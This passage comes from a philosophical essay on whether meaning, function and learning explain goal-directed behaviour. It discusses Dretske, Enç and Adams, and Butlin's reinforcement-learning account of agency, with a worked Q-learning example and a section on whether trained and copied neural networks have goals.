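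Something can last because of its effects without having a function. Butlin repeats an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a gas leak continues because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. Poisoning people is not the leak's function. Most accounts therefore require a particular kind of history, such as design, natural selection or learning from feedback.

The table applies the three ideas to the missile and to the examples that Dretske and his critics use.

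| Behaviour | Self-correcting? | Has a function? | Governed by meaning, according to Dretske? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile following an aircraft | Yes | Yes, from its designers | No |
| Thermostat turning on a heater | Yes | Yes, from its designers | No |
| Moth diving | Hardly, if it only drops | Yes, from selection | No |
| Scarlet gilia changing colour | Hardly | Yes, from selection | No |
| Trained bird pecking | Yes, if it follows a rolling pellet | Yes, from learning | Yes |

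Dretske can agree that moths dive in order to escape bats, if this means that the dive has that function, so the dive's having a purpose doesn't refute him. His argument shows at most that the meaning of the firing isn't why moths dive, which leaves open whether they have goals. The "yes" for the bird is also disputed, since Ludwig and others deny that the meaning of the bird's internal state explains its pecking.

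Fulda instead distinguishes missiles and thermostats, whose goals come from their designers, from organisms, which have goals of their own whether or not they have minds. Fulda treats having such goals as separate from having functions that come from natural selection. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* argues against treating all self-correcting organisms this way. If selection shaped an animal's response to each kind of situation, the animal no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does, because selection has in effect "pre-decided" what it will do. On this view, an organism acts for itself only when its evolutionary history leaves open what to do and it has to weigh several goals.

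The comparison with the lawnmower supports Dretske's feeling that the moth lacks something, but it doesn't show that what it lacks is learning. Selection may not have determined that a bird would peck at red pellets, but it did give the bird its tastes and its way of learning. And a bird that does whatever brought food last time isn't weighing several goals either.

### Classifying behaviour by its function

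Enç and Adams (1992), in *Functions and Goal Directedness*, noticed that functions and goals raise the same worry as meaning. The worry concerns properties that don't depend only on what a system is presently disposed to do in various circumstances. A thermostat connected to a heater by a falling tool works exactly like one wired by an electrician, but only the electrician's has the function of controlling the heater. It is then unclear what having that function could explain about how the thermostat works.

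This would not trouble Nagel, because persistence and plasticity are dispositions, and the accidental thermostat corrects the temperature just as well as the other one does. The worry applies only to accounts on which having a goal, like having a function, requires more than such dispositions.

Some theories identify an item's function by the past effects that explain why the item exists, while others identify it by what the item is likely to contribute in the future. Enç and Adams argued that neither approach easily accounts for what functions explain. They proposed that having a function, or being goal-directed, matters because it changes how we classify what we are trying to explain, not because it gives a system an additional way of causing things.

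Suppose one moth escapes a bat by dropping and another by flying in loops. A physiologist would describe two different movements, with different nerve impulses behind them. If we classify the movements by function, both are escapes, and we can explain both by the fact that responses of this kind have kept moths alive. A third moth might drop exactly as the first did, but because the cold has stiffened its wings. Its movement isn't an escape and needs a different explanation.

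In *Psychological Explanation and Behavior Broadly Conceived*, Peressini (1997) applies a similar idea to psychology. He argues that the basic units of behaviour are themselves goal-directed, so what an animal is doing depends on its history as well as on how its body moves. If so, even a complete explanation of the bodily movements would not explain the behaviour. Dretske also changed what psychologists explain, but he asked how an internal state C came to cause a movement M, not what kind of behaviour the movement belonged to.

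Classification has clear advantages over Dretske's requirement. Ludwig and Baker objected that a function which C acquires by coming to cause M cannot explain why C came to cause it. Classification avoids this problem because it need not exist before the thing it classifies. It is also compatible with the Negative View, since we can classify a moth's dive as an escape without claiming that selection explains why this particular moth has its wiring. And it applies equally to the moth and the trained bird, since both behaviours have functions.

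But classifications are easy to make. Dretske compared meaning to the fact that a brick that breaks a window came from Hoboken. We could sort broken windows by whether the brick came from Hoboken, and the brick's origin would then determine the kind of breakage, but it still wouldn't help explain why the glass broke.

Enç and Adams therefore need a reason to think that classifying things by function is better than classifying bricks by where they were made. One possible reason is that classifying by function supports general claims. If we know that a moth's dive is an escape from bats, we can expect moths on an island without bats to dive less over generations. Nothing comparable follows from calling a brick a Hoboken brick. This seems enough to justify talk of goals in biology, and also in engineering, where we can tell that a thermostat needs repair because we know what it is for.

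Enç and Adams's account does not show what Dretske wanted to show, that a belief's meaning helps to produce behaviour. Their general claims are about what such behaviour does and how it spreads, and they hold whether or not the function contributed anything to a particular dive. Similarly, if the belief about the beer only makes the man's walk to the kitchen an example of going for a beer, we learn what kind of walk it was but not whether the belief's meaning helped to produce it. Someone who is content with that can give up Dretske's requirement, but anyone who thinks that reasons must make a difference to what people do will find that Enç and Adams have answered a different question.

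### A classifier that meets Dretske's conditions

Dretske's account of action also has a problem with goals. For an output to count as an action, the system must have learned it partly because the internal state that causes it correlates with something in the environment. Any system that performs actions counts as an agent. Butlin argues that these conditions are too permissive.

His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. A neural network is a program made up of many simple connected units, and its output depends on the strengths, or weights, of the connections. AlexNet learned in the following way:

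1. It received an image, such as a photograph of a panda, and assigned a probability to each of the 1,000 categories.
2. The training program compared these probabilities with the correct label.
3. A method called gradient descent calculated how to change the weights slightly so as to reduce the error, and the program made the changes.
4. The program repeated this with many other images.

After enough training, a certain pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with images of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training connected the pattern to this output because the pattern occurred when the image showed a panda. AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, so on his account its outputs should count as actions. Butlin finds this implausible. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, and a heart has a function too, but neither pursues a goal.

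Dretske could reply that action also requires desire, which these conditions omit. On his account of desire, the movement has to produce what the animal wants, as the bird's pecking produces the taste of a pellet. Adding desire to the conditions would exclude AlexNet, because it receives the same labels whatever it outputs. Butlin's approach is different and excludes some systems whose outputs do produce rewards.

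The counterexample also suggests that being governed by meaning, in the way these conditions describe, is not enough to make behaviour goal-directed. If Dretske is right that learning makes meaning relevant, AlexNet's pattern may cause the output "panda" because it means "panda", even though AlexNet has no goal.

### Learning what an action leads to

According to Butlin, AlexNet has no way of learning to do one thing for the sake of another. It is trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and its outputs don't affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number called a reward, and the system's output helps determine its next input. A system that learns to play a video game this way receives an image of the screen, presses a button, and then receives a new image and any change in the score. The feedback doesn't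 specify which button was right. A good move may earn no points at the time but make a high score possible later.

One way to learn such moves is Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. When it has taken the action, it receives a reward R and finds itself in a new situation *s′*, where the best available action is *a′*. It then calculates how far its estimate was from what it has just found out:

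R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The system moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one, and this fraction is called the step size.

Suppose a bird learns in this way, with invented values of 0.9 for γ and 0.5 for the step size. The bird can turn over a leaf, which brings no reward but uncovers a red pellet. Eating the pellet brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Both estimates start at 0.

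On the first occasion, the bird turns the leaf and gets nothing. Its estimate for eating the pellet underneath is still 0, so the estimate for turning the leaf stays at 0. It then eats the pellet, and the estimate for eating rises to 0 + 0.5(10 − 0) = 5. On the second occasion, turning the leaf again brings no food, but it leads to a situation where the best action is now valued at 5. The estimate for turning the leaf therefore rises to 0 + 0.5(0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25.

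The table continues the calculation and adds another option, eating a crumb in plain view, which brings an immediate reward of 4 and ends the episode. The figures apply to a bird that has tried both options equally often.

| Times tried | Eating the pellet | Turning the leaf | Eating the crumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 6.19 | 3.75 |

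After three tries, turning the leaf has a higher value than eating the crumb, although it has never itself brought food. With more practice, the three values approach 10, 9 and 4. A bird that learned only from the immediate result of each action would never value turning the leaf, because that result is always 0.

Butlin calls such outputs instrumental and bases his own account of agency on them. On this account, an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must have the function of promoting a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of inputs and outputs.

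Q-learning is one process of this kind. A system can instead learn a model of its surroundings and use it to look several steps ahead before choosing an action. Or it can play an episode many times and average the total reward that followed each action, without keeping track of which situation led to which. Butlin counts all of these systems as agents. He excludes a robot whose programmer gave it an efficient route through a maze, because it hasn't learned its moves, although they are instrumental.

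Butlin also excludes systems that only learn which of several options brings the most reward, as a gambler might with a row of slot machines, because choosing one option doesn't change the situation in which the system chooses next. This may exclude more than he intends. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets because each peck brings food immediately is much like the gambler. If that is all it can learn, Butlin's account seems to imply that its pecking isn't an action, although he uses a bird of this kind to illustrate Dretske's theory. Real birds can presumably learn sequences as well, so they may still be agents, but they would be agents because of that ability, not because of the kind of learning in the example. Butlin acknowledges that his proposal still needs testing on living things.

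Another of Butlin's examples shows most clearly why history matters. Engineers could record what a game-playing agent does in every situation and train a second network to copy it by supervised learning. The second network would press the same buttons and reach the same scores. Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its training took no account of what its outputs led to. The usefulness of the moves explains why they were in the recordings, but not how the second network learned from them.

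The imitator would still recover from bad positions and reach a high score by different routes, just as the original does, so both are goal-directed by Nagel's standard. Butlin instead asks why each system does what it does, and he thinks the answers differ. This should not seem very strange to anyone who accepts that two physically identical thermostats can differ in function. Butlin also accepts the corresponding result that Swampman would not be an agent when he first appeared.

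Whether a language model counts as an agent on Butlin's account depends on its training. In his view, a model that learns only to predict the next word of existing texts isn't an agent. People usually use such a model to write longer passages, and each word it produces then becomes part of its next input. But its outputs didn't affect its inputs during training, so it could not learn to choose a word for the sake of what would follow. Developers often train models further by reinforcement learning, using people's ratings of their answers. If the rating of a whole answer can affect how likely the model is to begin that way again, this further training seems to provide what Butlin says is missing, though he doesn't draw that conclusion.

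None of this settles whether meaning explains what an agent does. The formula, like the simpler learning rule for pecking, has no term for what any internal state means. Hofmann and Schulte's objection about coincidences also applies to turning leaves. Butlin has proposed a better account of what it is to have a goal, but he does not address their criticism.

### Whether an artificial system can learn

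Dretske himself was less willing than Butlin to extend his theory to machines. Butlin notes that Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, denied that genuine artificial intelligence is possible. He argued that genuine intelligence must be a product of learning, which nothing artificial can be. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had mentioned learning in networks of simple units in *Explaining Behavior*.

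The claim makes sense if "artificial" means that a designer gave each part its job, as in a thermostat. *Robot Intentionality III*, a Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course page, quotes at length an essay by Dretske. He wrote that understanding thought requires a recipe for making it, and that the ingredients may not include thoughts, not even other people's. He also observed that some things need the right origin to be genuine. For example, even a perfect likeness of a Rembrandt is not a Rembrandt if someone else painted it.

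Training seems to undercut the claim because engineers don't install the connections a trained network ends up with. They choose how to arrange the units and how the weights will change, but the weights themselves depend on what happens during training. Nobody could have said at the start which connections would respond to pandas. If a bird's pecking is its own because the bird learned it, it is hard to see why a network's learned output should not also be its own, just because people built the network.

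In 1985, Dretske grouped dogs with machines. Both could respond to meaningful signs, he wrote in a paper quoted by the philosopher Ansgar Beckermann, but "it isn't the meaning of the signs that figures in the explanation" of what they do. One of his examples was a dog that detects marijuana. A trainer presumably taught the dog to do this, so under the theory Dretske published three years later, the dog's behavior would be one of the best examples of meaning explaining what an animal does.

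But his ban on using other people's thoughts as ingredients does count against AlexNet. AlexNet learned to output "panda" because people had given certain pictures that label, believing they showed pandas. If they had all believed the animals were bears, AlexNet would have learned to output "bear". Someone else's beliefs shaped the connection, as with the thermostat.

Reinforcement learning fits Dretske's theory better. A network that learns a video game is rewarded for whichever moves win points, whether or not anybody knows which moves those are. People chose the score as the reward, but natural selection likewise gave the bird its taste for pellets, and Dretske still counted the bird's learning as its own. On this reading, his 1993 claim is true of machines that come from the factory complete and probably of some that learn from labels, but it doesn't seem to be true of machines that learn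 from the results of their actions.

*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, distinguishes a system's acquiring an internal state from that state's becoming a representation. It argues that engineers could therefore load a machine in advance with states that don't yet represent anything but are "destined" to do so once the machine is at work. The distinction is sound, and Dretske's own account of recruitment relies on something similar, since the bird's visual state exists before it acquires its function. But if the engineers also connect the states to the machine's outputs, what the states later indicate can explain at most why those connections last.

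More recent work mostly treats learning, but not correlation alone, as a possible source of meaning in machines. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that machine learning researchers call almost any useful internal encoding a representation. An internal state may correlate with many things, and those correlations don't determine which of them it represents. They also cite a finding that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. To determine what a state represents, they draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback can give states functions without evolution. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, had already argued that some language models, especially those trained partly on people's ratings, may have the kind of history that gives their states a meaning of their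 own.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, rely partly on experiments with a network that learned to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a second program to tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they altered the activity to match a different board, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the internal states carry information and cause the outputs. It doesn't show that the states cause the outputs because of what they mean, since altering a state's meaning in this way also alters its physical properties. Goldstein and Levinstein also compare training to natural selection. They argue that weights that reduce error tend to remain, and that it doesn't matter for meaning that the changes, unlike mutations,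 are not random. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have goals.

### Training one network and choosing among several

The comparison with natural selection matters more to Dretske than to people who only want to know whether a network's states have meaning. If training were selection in Sober's sense, it would explain which networks exist but not why a given network has its connections. Butlin compares training with selection at some length but doesn't ask whether it is selection in this sense, so answering that question requires applying Sober's classroom example to networks.

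Gradient descent looks like a developmental process. It alters the weights of a single network, which mislabels pandas at the start and labels them correctly by the end. It therefore resembles Sam's lessons with his grandmother, not the school's admission rule. If the training images had been different, the same network would have ended up with different weights. As with the rat, this claim doesn't depend on origin essentialism, because the network already existed when training began.

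Gradient descent calculates a change to a network's weights and makes it. It does not sort through possible sets of weights and keep the good ones, because the network never had most of those sets. A set it never had was not eliminated in the way a slow moth is when a bat eats it. Even if training did work by removing bad connections, it would be like the removal of synapses in a single bird, which can explain a trait of that bird.

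Suppose engineers train ten networks from different starting weights, find that three of them label more than 80% of new images correctly, and release only those three. Their choice explains why all the released networks pass 80%, but not why network 7, one of the three, does, because network 7 was just as accurate before anybody tested it. To explain its accuracy, we would have to describe its starting weights and its training.

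The two processes can also alternate. Engineers might copy the best network, make random changes to the copies, keep the best of these, and repeat this many times. No network would learn during its own existence. A network from the hundredth round would be like a moth whose ancestors escaped bats, and the dispute about the Negative View would apply to it.

Copying also creates a difficulty for networks that have learned. After training, a company may load the weights onto thousands of computers. Butlin says that his claims concern particular implementations, which suggests that each running copy is a separate system. But a copy made after training has never been trained itself. It inherited all its connections from a predecessor, much as a moth inherits the genes for its wiring from its parents, so nothing that its own states indicated helped to form those connections.

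Dretske's requirement concerns why C causes M in one individual, so whether a copied network meets it depends on what we count as the individual. If the individual is the network, wherever it runs, then every copy learned what the original learned. If it is the copy on one computer, then by Dretske's standard meaning governs its outputs no more than it governs the moth's dive. The question hardly arises for animals, because a bird cannot transfer its trained connections to another bird. Butlin holds that a network remains an agent after it has stopped learning, since its outputs still result from the right kind of process. The same could be said of a copy only if a process that took place in another system can count as part of the copy's history, and Dretske denied this in the case of the moth.
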